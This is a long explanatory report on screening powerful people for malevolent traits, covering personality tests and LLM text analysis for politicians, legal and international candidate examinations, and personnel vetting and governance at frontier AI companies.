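Text analysis replaces an overall impression with a fixed procedure. The psychologist David Winter measured presidents' need for power by counting images of power in their inaugural addresses. A 2,000-word speech with 12 such images would score 6 per 1,000 words. Two coders agreed in more than 85% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. Biographers agree much less, because rating a character requires more judgement than counting images. But speechwriters draft most inaugural addresses, and a president can want power without being willing to abuse it.

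*Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) describes a language model that lists every politician and party a speaker mentions, finds the relevant passages and rates the speaker's emotional attitude towards each one. Its results were significantly better on speeches in the original language than on machine translations. A similar method could show whether a politician's hostility towards opponents is growing, but not whether the politician is cruel, since attacking the government is part of an opposition politician's job.

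Inferring personality itself is harder. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025), Zhu, Jin and Coifman had three language models read interviews in which American adults described recent emotional and social experiences. The models estimated each person's answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire, and the researchers compared the estimates with the real answers of 518 people. The item "tends to be lazy" had the highest correlation, 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the differences between people's answers. When the models rated five broad traits directly, only conscientiousness had a correlation above 0.15. The models also greatly overestimated how many people were highly agreeable, which would be a serious fault in a test meant to find disagreeable people.

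The ratings were consistent, even though they were not valid. When the researchers ran one model three times, its scores for all five traits had reliabilities above 0.80.

Zhu and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025. Much stronger models now exist and may extract more from the same text, but the comparison with self-ratings is also limited, because ten items measure five traits only roughly and people can fake their answers.

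More text might help. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested how well models predict people's politics from posts on Debate.org and Reddit, and found that combining predictions from many posts made them much more accurate. A prime minister has usually produced far more text than any of the people Zhu and colleagues studied. But if a model can recognise a speaker's politics, those politics may influence its judgement of the speaker's character. Its training data will also include a great deal about any famous leader, so it may repeat the leader's reputation while appearing to analyse a speech.

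### Prediction or hindsight

Suppose callousness had no effect on leaders' conduct, but knowing that a leader had ordered a massacre led experts to rate that leader one standard deviation more callous. Their ratings would separate the leaders who had ordered massacres from the rest with an AUC of 0.76, even though the experts had predicted nothing.

Lilienfeld and colleagues gave three replies to this objection to their study of presidents. The experts did not know that their answers would be used to estimate psychopathy. Fearless dominance was also linked to outcomes that few people would associate with it, such as good relations with Congress. And in most analyses it still predicted performance after they adjusted for other traits that hindsight might have inflated, such as extraversion and intellectual brilliance. These replies make it unlikely that hindsight explains everything. But a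 biographer who knows that a presidency succeeded may remember the young politician as more confident, persuasive and calm, all of which raise the fearless dominance score.

In an article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, some critics of the Goldwater rule say they had predicted since late 2016 that Trump would disastrously mismanage a crisis, and they present the pandemic as confirmation. A forecast is better evidence than a diagnosis made afterwards. But many of Trump's opponents without psychiatric training expected the same, so the forecast does not show that clinical expertise added anything.

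A fairer test would use only material from before each leader took office, with names and parties removed where possible. Raters from different political camps would score it, and the researchers would publish the scores with a definition of harm that covered acts such as jailing critics or ignoring court orders. After several years, they would check whether the scores predicted harm better than the leader's past conduct and the country's institutions did. Mayors and regional governors would be better subjects than presidents, because there are thousands of them and most raters would not recognise them.

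## Who could require politicians to be tested

Nobody in the United States can currently make a candidate for president or Congress take a character test, and requiring candidates to pass one would almost certainly need a constitutional amendment. Some other countries have fewer obstacles. Indonesia introduced a personality test and a psychiatric interview for presidential candidates in 2004, though examiners look for illness and incapacity, not malevolence. Parties, legislatures and voters could screen politicians without a new law.

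| Possible screener | What it could do with a result | How a candidate could escape or capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution or statute | Make a pass a condition of office | Challenge the law in court, or win a majority and rewrite it |
| Election authority | Keep someone who fails off the ballot | Influence who appoints the officials or examiners |
| Legislature | Reject a nominee, or use the result in an inquiry | Rely on party allies for votes |
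| Political party | Refuse to nominate someone | Take over the party, or stand for another one |
| Appointing executive | Withhold or withdraw an appointed post | Win the leader's favour, or seek elected office instead |
| Press and voters | Publicise the result, or vote for someone else | Refuse the test, or persuade supporters to distrust it |

### What US law allows

The Constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen who is at least 35 and has lived in the country for 14 years. The rules for Congress also cover only age, citizenship and residence. In 1967 the House of Representatives refused to seat Adam Clayton Powell, whose district had re-elected him, because a committee had found that he misused public money. The Supreme Court ruled in *Powell v. McCormack* (1969) that the House could not exclude an elected member who met the Constitution's requirements.

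Arkansas later tried to keep long-serving members of Congress off the ballot, while still letting voters write in their names. In *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995), the Court ruled 5 to 4 that states cannot add qualifications either, even indirectly. Both cases concerned Congress, but the reasoning probably applies to the presidency too. A constitutional amendment would need approval from 38 states, normally after a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress.

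A weaker law could require candidates to take a test and publish the result, whatever it was. California passed a similar law in 2019, requiring presidential candidates to release five years of tax returns to appear on its primary ballot. A federal judge blocked the law, and the California Supreme Court then struck it down under the state constitution. Federal law does require candidates to report their finances, but those who don't face penalties and stay on the ballot. Congress might try the same approach with test results, though a compulsory psychological examination is much more intrusive than a list of investments.

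States have more freedom to set rules for their own offices, but the Constitution still protects candidates' privacy. Georgia once required candidates for governor and other senior state posts to pass a urine test for illegal drugs. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *Chandler v. Miller* (1997). It noted that Georgia had shown no drug problem among its politicians, and that candidates could choose the test date and abstain beforehand. A state that wanted to test for malevolence would face similar questions about whether the test was needed and how easily candidates could prepare for it.

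### Appointed officials and the 25th Amendment

Elected federal officials need no security clearance, so screening is easier for presidential appointees. The Senate can reject nominees to senior posts for almost any reason. In 1989 it voted 53 to 47 against John Tower, the nominee for defence secretary, after senators read an FBI report that included allegations of heavy drinking. But the FBI does background checks for the president, who can limit or bypass them. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered temporary top-secret clearances for chosen staff whose checks were unfinished.

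Congress can remove a president through impeachment, but only for "high crimes and misdemeanors" such as bribery. A test score is not a crime, though it might influence how senators interpret the president's conduct.

Under the 25th Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president "unable" to do the job, and the vice president then takes over. If the president objects, keeping the vice president in charge requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress may give the cabinet's role to another body, and Jamie Raskin, a House Democrat, proposed one in 2017 and 2020. Under the 2020 bill, a 17-member commission of doctors and former senior officials would have examined the president if Congress asked. Neither bill became law.

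Raskin's commission would have looked for incapacity, for example from illness or drug use. A callous president may be able to do the job, and was probably just as callous when elected. The vice president would also have to agree to any declaration of incapacity, and presidential candidates choose their own running mates.

### Indonesia's examination of presidential candidates

Indonesia's constitution requires a president to be mentally and physically able to carry out the duties of the office. Its election commission, the KPU, set out how to check this in *Technical Guidance for the Evaluation of the Mental and Physical Competence* (2004). Candidates spent about seven hours in hospital, including 90 minutes for the MMPI, the inventory at issue in the Rent-A-Center case, and an hour for a psychiatric interview. They failed if doctors found any of the listed disabilities, which included psychosis,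 a "personality complex" and poor eyesight.

Abdurrahman Wahid, a former president who had suffered several strokes and was nearly blind, failed the examination that year. A news report archived by APSN (2004) said many people saw the health rules as an attempt to keep him out. Agence France-Presse's *Gus Dur loses appeal against health ruling* (2004) reports that the Constitutional Court and the Supreme Court both rejected challenges to the rules, which his supporters said discriminated against disabled people. Wahid then sued the KPU, the health ministry and the doctors' association for nearly $110 million, according to VOA's *Indonesia's Wahid Files Lawsuit Over Election Disqualification* (2004).

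For Indonesia's 2024 presidential election, the election commission (KPU) issued *Pedoman Teknis Pemeriksaan Kesehatan Bakal Calon Presiden dan Wakil Presiden* (2023), which allowed four and a half hours for the mental examination alone. The KPU picked the hospital, normally from three that the health ministry recommended, and the hospital's director appointed the examiners. The examiners, who could not be party members or a candidate's personal doctor, had to declare each candidate able or unable to serve. Candidates could not use a second opinion to contest the verdict. The Jakarta Post's *Presidential, VP hopefuls can be replaced if unfit* (2018) reports that for the previous election, the KPU said it would ask parties to replace anyone who failed.

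The list of disorders for 2024 included personality disorders and a "potential" personality disorder, meaning rigid behaviour that would cause problems under stress. This could catch some malevolent people, but the KPU's definition of a personality disorder required distress or impairment, so a callous person who was contented and successful would not meet it. The KPU also wrote that a president should be able to put the public's interests above personal ones, but for mental health it asked only whether candidates could observe, analyse, decide and communicate.

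All three pairs of candidates passed, and the KPU's chair gave no details of their medical condition, according to Tempo's *KPU Declares Running Presidential Candidates Pass Medical Check Up*. The examination took place at an army hospital while one candidate, Prabowo Subianto, was defence minister. The Indonesian Doctors' Association (IDI), which had helped with the examinations in 2004 and 2009, had not been invited to take part by 18 October 2023, according to VOI's *IDI*. On 19 October, two days before the first scheduled examination, the KPU's *Perubahan atas Keputusan Komisi Pemilihan Umum Nomor 1374 Tahun 2023* (2023) added psychiatrists to a mental-health team that had consisted of clinical psychologists. Outsiders had little way to check the verdicts, though none of this shows that they were wrong.

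In January 2017, the Supreme Court restored Lukmanul Hakim to the ballot for regent, the head of a district, in Aceh Tamiang. A hospital had declared him psychologically unfit, and did so again when an election supervisory body ordered a second examination. Sartika quotes the ruling in *Analisis Putusan Terhadap Pembatalan Calon Kepala Daerah Aceh Tamiang*. The court found that the examination had no fixed, measurable standard and used too few instruments. The hospital's reports did not name the examiners or describe their findings. By the time election officials complied with the ruling, Hakim had only about four weeks left to campaign.

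Later criteria for local candidates, which Sartika also lists, included self-control, "moral character" and the quality of a person's relationships. These criteria come much closer to a test for malevolence, but they are harder to define than poor eyesight, so they could easily lead to similar disputes. Opponents can contest a pass as well as a fail. The Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Central Mamberamo KPU* (2025) reports that in a 2025 case over another district election, the local commission had to defend its finding that a candidate was physically and mentally fit.

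A group of advocates in Indonesia argued that vice-presidential candidates should have proven honesty and integrity as well as sufficient mental ability, according to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Advocates Petition for Vision and Cognitive Competence in VP Candidates* (2025).

### Other countries' rules for candidates

The Philippines has had a dispute much like the American ones. Its Congress required candidates to take drug tests, but in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled the requirement unlawful for senators because it added to the qualifications set by the constitution.

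Iran's constitution requires a president to be trustworthy and pious. The Guardian Council, half of whose members are clerics appointed by the Supreme Leader, decides who may stand. In 2021 it approved seven of the 592 people who had registered and excluded several prominent rivals of the eventual winner, Ebrahim Raisi. The council judges loyalty and religious standing without a psychological test, but its record shows that an election authority can use a vague character requirement to exclude rivals when one faction controls the appointments.

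### Party vetting

A party can usually turn someone down early in their career without proving anything in court. British parties already decide who may stand under their name. In 2007, the psychologists Jo Silvester and Christina Dykes reported on an assessment centre that the Conservative Party used to choose parliamentary candidates. Candidates who did better on critical thinking and in a structured interview tended to gain larger swings to the party at the 2005 election. This shows that a party can run a serious selection process, but the study did not measure how candidates later behaved in power.

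American parties have less control over their nominees, because voters choose most of them in primaries. In 1991 national Republican leaders disowned David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, but he still reached the run-off for governor of Louisiana as a Republican.

Parties also want to win, so they may ignore a bad result or keep it secret. George Santos's campaign commissioned a background study in 2021 that found many false claims about his career and education. Some advisers urged him to withdraw, but he won a seat in Congress in 2022. National newspapers exposed the falsehoods only after the election, and the House expelled him a year later. A party leader who feared exposure could choose the vetting staff or cancel the checks.

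### Psychologists as gatekeepers

The psychologist Steve Taylor wants every government to employ psychologists to assess potential leaders. *How to stop psychopaths and narcissists from winning positions of power* (Taylor, 2021) adapts the management researcher Clive Boddy's proposal that companies screen candidates for leadership. Taylor distrusts questionnaires because manipulative people can lie on them. *The problem of pathocracy* (Taylor, 2021) suggests combining ratings from former supervisors and co-workers with a study of the candidate's life. Psychologists would also interview childhood friends, relatives and teachers about early signs of callousness.

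Taylor admits having no clear strategy for introducing such assessments and does not say who could enforce them. Memories of a famous person's childhood are also unreliable, since a teacher who dislikes a politician may remember a normal playground fight as cruelty.

Taylor accepts that psychologists could become kingmakers and might be corrupted, but considers this less dangerous than having "no safeguards at all" on who seeks power. That phrase overstates the problem, because courts, elections and a free press already provide some protection. A captured screening body could weaken all three.

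Other psychologists were sceptical in *Psychology's role in preventing pathocracy* (The Psychologist, 2021). Jenny Webb thought that such a public bid for influence would expose the profession to a charge of "self-serving grandiosity". She preferred to study the conditions that produce ruthless people, help them rise and make the public support them. Richard Hammersley warned that some successful psychologists have extreme personalities themselves and might use assessments as a weapon. He added that ordinary people have committed some of the worst atrocities because they were convinced they were right, and that a personality test would not catch them.

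### Voluntary tests and published results

Candidates could also take a test voluntarily and publish the result, which would avoid most of the legal problems. In theory, this could pressure everyone to take part. Suppose scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, higher scores are worse, and voters assume that anyone who doesn't publish has the average score of those who don't. At first that average is 50, so everyone below 50 gains by publishing. The average for the rest is then 75, so everyone below 75 publishes too. This continues until only the worst candidates haven't published.

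Real voters may not treat silence this way. Most major US presidential candidates had released their tax returns for decades before Donald Trump declined to in 2016 and won. Candidates can also control what they publish. In 2015 Trump released a glowing letter about his health signed by his doctor, Harold Bornstein, who said in 2018 that Trump had dictated it.

A candidate could also practise in private and publish only a good result. A malevolent person has a 20% chance of passing a test with a sensitivity of 80%. If they took it five times and the errors were unrelated, they would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once. An independent body would therefore have to register each test beforehand and publish every result.

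### Whether voters would act on the results

In a 2023 Fox News poll, about three quarters of US voters favoured mental competency tests for politicians over 75. But those tests check for cognitive decline, and voters may feel differently about a test for malevolent traits that their favourite candidate could fail.

Evidence on whether information changes votes is mixed. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied Brazilian towns that the government had picked at random for audits. They reported in 2008 that corrupt mayors were less likely to win re-election if the audit came out before the vote, especially where local radio could spread the news. In 2019, however, Thad Dunning and colleagues combined the results of coordinated field experiments in several countries and found that giving voters information about politicians' performance had no effect on average. A personality score would probably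 persuade fewer people than an audit, because it does not show that the politician did anything wrong.

Party loyalty weakens the effect further. In a 2020 study, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between invented candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures such as ignoring court rulings. They estimated that only about 3.5% of voters would abandon their preferred candidate for supporting such a measure.

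Some voters may prefer a ruthless candidate. In a 2021 experiment by Alessandro Nai, Jürgen Maier and Jug Vranić, Americans generally disliked an invented politician with dark traits, but people with darker traits of their own disliked that politician less. Hemant Kakkar and Niro Sivanathan found in 2017 that economic uncertainty makes dominant leaders more appealing. Dominance differs from malevolence, but frightened voters might take a high score on a test for malevolent traits as proof of strength.

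Published results would therefore probably matter most in primaries and internal party contests. Voters there can reject a candidate without helping the opposing party, and the few who change their minds could decide a close race.

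## Vetting staff at frontier AI companies

An AI company has more freedom to vet its staff than a state has to test its politicians. As long as it obeys employment law, it can require a check for a job or for access to a particular system. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, already do this, and in June 2026 the US government offered to help. The companies are mainly concerned about insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access misuses it, so they screen for foreign ties, debt and vulnerability to blackmail, but hardly screen for cruelty or callousness.

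### What companies do now

An ordinary commercial background check usually covers only criminal records and past jobs, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation of the further measures taken by the leading AI companies. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching the company's own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

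Anthropic told investors that people have applied for jobs under false identities and that it expects more to do so. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who got remote IT jobs at US companies using stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. A careful identity check can catch an impostor, but it doesn't test a genuine applicant's character.

Anthropic also warned that governments and competitors could pressure people after they join, so companies monitor staff as well as checking applicants. Anthropic describes its vetting as strict, but outsiders can't judge how good companies' checks are because companies publish few details, partly to avoid helping people evade the checks.

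### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into a television. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, and OpenAI dismissed him. According to the criminal complaint, cameras had recorded him about six times in September near the room, which he had no authority to use. OpenAI then put a camera inside, and the FBI says it showed him checking behind the television. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

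Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, but they say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who reportedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

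In November a judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond and said the government had no "spy story" at that point, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors objected that the defence was treating their investigation as finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

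Even a conviction would reveal little about vetting during hiring. Public accounts of the case do not describe the checks OpenAI ran before Alfozan joined in July 2025. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) notes that his LinkedIn profile lists Meta as a previous employer. An employment check might therefore have shown a normal career. A review of his foreign contacts might have identified the royal, if they were already in touch, but many innocent people have influential contacts in their home country.

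The case is more informative about access. OpenAI itself found the device and used its own AI models to help trace it to an employee. Prosecutors say he had no right to enter the room. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew the same lesson and called for tighter controls on what employees can reach. The charge does not involve cruelty, so the case is not evidence for or against testing staff for malevolent traits.

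An earlier case at Google shows more clearly what insider-threat vetting is for. In 2024 a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, an engineer there, for stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A jury has since convicted him. A check on outside business interests might have caught him sooner.

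### Offers of government help

President Trump briefly offers companies help with vetting staff in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mostly concerns the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. He gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The help may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence and improving security for data centres. No company has to accept. The memorandum does not specify which employees to check, what to look for or what should happen to someone who fails.

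Gekker and colleagues write that the government could sponsor full security clearances for some AI staff, or run a shorter investigation that borrows parts of the clearance process, such as a search for ties to foreign intelligence services. Investigators would check mostly the same things as for a clearance, plus social media. The company would repeat the checks periodically and whenever someone's access grew significantly.

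*AI Security Priorities* ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities at a workshop, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score combined importance with the effort required and how much others were already doing. Background checks did not make the top ten for importance alone, so the experts apparently saw them as a fairly easy improvement but not one of the most urgent. The ranking reflects the opinions of a small group, not measurements of how many thefts vetting prevents.

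### An access ladder

Just Security proposes stricter checks for people with more dangerous access. Defence contractors and chipmakers already use "technology control plans" to decide who may see export-controlled technology, and AI companies could adapt them. The greatest concern is model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because someone with a copy can run the model without the company's safeguards.

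| What the person can do | What could go wrong | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, with no access to unreleased models | Leaking business plans | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
| Query unreleased models, or test them for help with weapons or hacking | Obtaining dangerous information | Travel, contacts and business ties in certain countries |
| Move model weights or disable safeguards | Stealing or sabotaging a model | Detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from security clearances |

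Suppose an engineer joins to work on billing software. The company confirms her identity and right to work and checks her name against the lists. Two years later she moves to a team that tests whether an unreleased model could help someone design a pathogen, and the company asks about her regular travel and continuing contacts abroad. When she later joins the handful of people who copy weights between data centres, the company examines her finances and starts monitoring her record continuously. If she goes back to billing, she should lose the extra access, and most of the monitoring can stop.

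The level of vetting depends on access rather than seniority, so a junior engineer who maintains the servers may need a stricter check than a vice-president of marketing. This also gives the company a reason to keep the group that needs the strictest checks small. Cutting the number of people who can move model weights from 200 to 20 leaves 180 fewer people for the company to investigate at that level and for a foreign agency to try to recruit.

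The SL5 Standard for AI Security, from the SL5 Task Force, also has tiers, each with stricter vetting, monitoring and access controls than the one below. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that the research organisation RAND set out in 2024. A company at that level should be able to withstand most attacks by the most capable foreign governments. Gekker and colleagues think reaching Level 5 would take more than five years, and they treat personnel rules as only one layer of the defence.

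### Why these checks miss cruelty

All of these schemes screen mainly for employees whom someone could recruit, bribe or blackmail. Suppose two engineers apply for the highest level of clearance. One is kind and scrupulous but sends money to relatives in China, travels there every year and is deep in debt after a divorce, so investigators would question this engineer at length. The other enjoys humiliating junior colleagues and feels no guilt about it, but has no debts, foreign ties or criminal record, so investigators might well grant clearance within days.

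Security vetting overlaps somewhat with screening for malevolent traits. A callous person may be more willing to sell secrets, and a record of fraud or violence would worry any investigator. The government's clearance guidelines also cover manipulative and exploitative behaviour, so a company that adopted all of them would screen a little more broadly. But the factors that Just Security picks out for the most sensitive AI jobs are foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability.

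The gap exists partly because the two kinds of screening address different risks. Insider-threat teams want to stop theft and sabotage. Advocates of trait screening also worry about people who stay loyal to the company but do harm through their work, for example by ignoring warning signs or training a model to serve their own ends. Such people don't need to steal anything, and investigators would find no foreign payments to them.

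*Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*, a forum post by Jamie Harris (2024), proposed testing AI staff for malevolent traits. It suggested that small improvements in measurement might be enough to persuade the first few organisations, and that human-resources firms could then spread the tests more widely. For AI companies this seems to get the order wrong, because most of the people rejected by a slightly better test would still be harmless.

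### What a trait test would have to show

The base-rate problem is the same here as for politicians. If 1% of staff have strongly malevolent traits, the example test (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity) would flag mostly harmless people. If a company tested only the 50 people in the top tier, it would wrongly flag just five or so, but in about two thirds of such groups, everyone flagged would be harmless.

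Before adding such a test, a company would need evidence that the scores predict misconduct by AI staff, such as falsifying safety results, retaliating against colleagues or deliberately breaking security rules. The scores would also have to improve on predictions made from the references and work records the company already has.

Sabotage is probably too rare to study directly. Suppose researchers followed 5,000 employees, and those who later did something seriously wrong had scored half a standard deviation higher than the rest. The study would almost certainly detect the difference if there were 100 wrongdoers, but would have only about a one-in-three chance if there were 10 saboteurs. Even a clear result would be a weak basis for judging individuals, because the two groups' scores would overlap heavily.

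Faking makes the study harder to design. People who know their scores are only for research have little reason to fake, so their results would not show how the test works on applicants. But if the company rejects every applicant with a high score, it never learns how those people would have behaved. The company could tell applicants, truthfully, that their scores may count, and then ignore the scores of a randomly chosen half. Managers would not see the scores, and new hires would start at the lowest level, where malevolent people could do the least damage.

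Companies could also adopt the two-person rule used in nuclear programmes, which does not depend on personality tests. If moving model weights requires two people's approval and 1% of staff are malevolent, the chance that a randomly chosen pair are both malevolent is one in 10,000. The actual protection is weaker, because a manipulative person could deceive or bully an honest partner.

### Vetting as evidence in risk reports

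Companies may also use vetting to persuade regulators that their models are safe. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for the resulting reports. It argues that an insider needs means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm, and it treats vetting as evidence about motive.

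Under this proposal, a company would describe its background checks for high-risk jobs, list breaches of security rules whether or not anyone meant harm, and report how many people it had flagged. Delaney and colleagues argue that thorough vetting, few people flagged and strong deterrence would support a *safety case*, a structured argument that the company has kept the risk acceptably low. They add that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are especially hard to catch. Anthropic acknowledged in a February 2026 risk report that one of its main security standards does not cover sophisticated insiders.

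A low number of flags is as ambiguous as a low failure rate in police integrity tests, since the company may be bad at noticing problems. Delaney and colleagues also recommend exercises in which testers pose as malicious insiders. These are more informative because the company knows how many attacks there were and can count how many it missed. But they would not reveal an employee's motives, and a strategically malevolent employee would probably not be flagged.

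The public would see little of this evidence. Delaney and colleagues want companies to confidentially send regulators the details of their defences against insiders, since a malicious employee could use a published version as a guide. That is sensible, but it means regulators would be the only outsiders able to check whether the vetting works.

### Costs to foreign staff, speed and dissent

Checks on foreign ties most affect the people the AI industry depends on. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to an estimate cited by Just Security. Just Security argues for judging people by their conduct and contacts instead of their nationality, to avoid driving researchers to competitors such as China.

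In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Graded vetting would be much less disruptive than a blanket restriction like this, but an employee who needs an export licence still has to stay away from the controlled work until the government decides.

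Just Security suggests that government officials vetting AI company staff could keep sensitive intelligence to themselves and send the company only a recommendation about someone's access. This would protect secret sources, but the employee could lose a job without learning why. Officials could also use such recommendations against people whose politics they dislike, as critics accuse the Trump administration of doing with security clearances.

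Strict rules also slow research down. Gekker and colleagues warn that such rules can leave a project dependent on one cleared person and make a company less attractive to talented applicants. Competition makes companies reluctant to accept these delays. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) quotes Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, as writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". It also describes staff who took concerns about weak security to OpenAI's leaders and board, starting before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Some came to think management cared more about keeping up with rivals. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security.

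Those employees were trying to make the company safer, but an insider-threat team might have trouble telling such people from spies. A whistleblower and a thief may both read documents outside their work, copy files and contact outsiders privately. Delaney and colleagues count personal grievances and "misguided ideological motivations" among the reasons insiders go rogue, and a manager could easily apply either label to someone who thinks the company is being reckless.

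There is little public evidence that AI companies have used vetting against dissenters. The closest known dispute involves Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says the company had earlier given him a formal warning for sending board members a memo about poor security. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his firing.

SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who work on catastrophic risks and report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. But an executive can present retaliation as a security investigation, especially if the insider-threat team reports to that executive. Companies could make this harder by requiring someone outside management to approve any investigation of an employee who has recently raised a safety concern.

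## Vetting the people who run AI companies

The leaders of AI companies are harder to vet than their staff because they usually control the vetting. A chief executive can dismiss the security team and choose the firm that does the background checks, and sometimes controls the votes that elect the board. Leaders can also do great harm without breaking any rule. Unlike a saboteur, who has to act in secret, a chief executive can openly bring forward a release date or close a safety team, and most staff will treat the order as legitimate.

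An order to dissolve a team that works on AI risks reveals little about the person who gave it. Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any mental task). She testified that she learned in late 2024 that the company was dissolving her team (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A callous leader might make that decision, but so might a kind one who thought other teams could do the work better.

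### Who could act on a bad finding

If a careful investigation found that a chief executive habitually deceived and exploited people, the board could usually dismiss that person without having to prove misconduct. But a chief executive who controls the shareholder votes could replace the directors.

| Company | Who can dismiss its leader | Who has power over them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board | A trust elects most directors, and seven co-founders control most other votes |
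| OpenAI | The board | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company, Alphabet | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta | The board | Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Its parent company, SpaceX | SpaceX's founder and chief executive, Elon Musk |

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has a boss who could dismiss him, while Zuckerberg and Musk could vote out directors who turned against them. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Bret Taylor chairs both OpenAI's company board and its foundation. The foundation is therefore a less independent check than the table suggests.

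Anthropic divides control in an unusual way. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust's members as "financially disinterested". The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors.

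According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the votes of the founders' share split in the same proportions as the public's if a majority of the founders cannot agree. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A malevolent founder would therefore need at least three allies to direct the share, and directors chosen by the trust could in principle dismiss a chief executive whom the founders supported.

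But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The structure probably protects better against a dangerous founder acting alone than against one who is popular with colleagues and staff.

According to Anthropic's filing, public shareholders will generally be unable to affect the result of any vote. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 also had more than one class of shares, which usually gives insiders most of the votes.

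No US regulator approves the people who run AI companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission can ask a court to bar someone from leading any public company, but only after a violation such as securities fraud. In 2018 it sought to bar Elon Musk over his tweets about taking Tesla private. Musk settled without admitting wrongdoing, gave up the chairmanship for three years and stayed on as chief executive.

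Governments have more influence as customers. A US company that does classified work generally needs security clearances for its top manager and a few other key officers, so the government already vets some executives. A company can avoid much of this vetting by putting the classified work in a subsidiary with its own cleared leaders. Governments may also use contracts to punish a company for its policies. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on the military use of its models. The dispute was unresolved that June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

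### How OpenAI removed and rehired Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its work. The announcement gave no examples. Four of the six directors made the decision: the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman.

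Much of the evidence became public only through a lawsuit that Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, brought against the company and Altman. Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he said he had used a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks, and had not shown Altman the memo because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear".

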